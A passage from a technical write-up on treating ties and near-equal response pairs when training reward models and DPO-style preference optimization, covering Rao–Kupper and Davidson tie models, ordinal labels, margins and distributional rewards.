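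| Recorded as a tie | 0 |
| Dropped | Any |

Dropping near-equal pairs from training places no limit on the reward gap between such responses, and the gap can become very large. Chen, Yang and colleagues had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the most similar scores formed a tied pair. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, the reward gaps for new tied pairs averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the model often gave very different rewards to translations of almost equal quality.

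Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, reduced that spread to 4.8 but made the translations worse. The team then tried two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that include ties. In the Rao–Kupper version, a response wins only if its advantage exceeds a threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − α)

In the Rao–Kupper version, the chance of a tie is the probability left over after the two chances of winning. With α = log 3, two equal responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. The Davidson version makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. With either version, adding ties no longer harmed the translations, and the trained model stayed closer to its starting point. Under Rao–Kupper, the gaps for new tied pairs averaged 0.0, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

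*Reward Lightning* (2026) reports a similar result for a reward model that scores videos. Training with the plain Bradley–Terry loss often produced sizeable score gaps between tied videos, while a version of the loss that accounts for ties kept those gaps near zero.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use a simpler method that keeps the ordinary loss. They record a tie as half a vote for each response and "slightly better" as, for example, three quarters of a vote for one. They simulated annotators with a strong reward model and compared labels with two, three and five levels. For one base model, accuracy on RewardBench was 76.7% with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. For another, it was 82.4% with two levels and 85.8% with either three or five. Replacing a quarter of clear labels with ties, while keeping the total number of labels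 at 32,768, raised accuracy by about 1 point on data similar to the training set and had little effect on RewardBench. When every label was a tie, the reward model learned nothing useful, because giving all responses the same score fits such data perfectly.

The method assumes that labels match the population's preferences on average. If annotators choose "slightly better" when only 60% of people would agree, recording the label as 75% teaches the reward model a gap of 1.1 instead of the true 0.4. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Few annotators could estimate that percentage reliably, but they don't need to estimate it to label a tie.

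Margins are riskier for close pairs. SimPO subtracts a fixed margin from the reward gap before calculating the loss, so with a margin of 1, the gradient with respect to the gap for two equal responses has size 0.73 instead of 0.5. The formula matches Rao–Kupper's for a win, as Chen, Yang and colleagues point out for a similar loss, but SimPO has no tie term to keep the rewards of near-equal responses close. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* uses a smaller margin for pairs with a small gap. Meta based Llama 2's margins on annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred a response, which has a similar effect if annotators can judge that strength.

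### More labels and distributions of rewards

Finding out which of two near-equal responses is better takes many labels. If annotators prefer one response 55% of the time, it takes about 780 labels to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing that preference from an even split. Showing that the pair is close takes far fewer. Five annotators would all agree on such a pair only 7% of the time, compared with 59% if each had a 90% chance of choosing the better response.

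A limited literature search found no study that compared reward models trained on more labels per pair with reward models trained on more pairs, at the same labeling budget. Zhang and colleagues compared majority labels with all labels, but they used the same annotations for both, so their result shows only that teams shouldn't discard votes they already have.

With several labels per pair, a reward model can also predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one score. This would separate near-copies, which get similar rewards from every annotator, from divisive responses, whose rewards vary widely even though their average gap is also zero. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of this approach.

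Zhang and colleagues' distributional reward models detected divided pairs better than their standard reward models did, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The standard models had done slightly worse than guessing at finding strongly split pairs, so the distributional models are still far from perfect. A developer could use such a model to distinguish divided pairs from near-equal ones, then ask the user what they want when a pair is divided and leave the language model unchanged when it is near-equal.

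A team could label most pairs once, with a tie option, and have many annotators judge only a few hundred randomly chosen pairs. How often those annotators call a tie when opinion is evenly split would help set α in the Rao–Kupper loss, and how often they contradict an obvious winner would help set ε in a robust loss.
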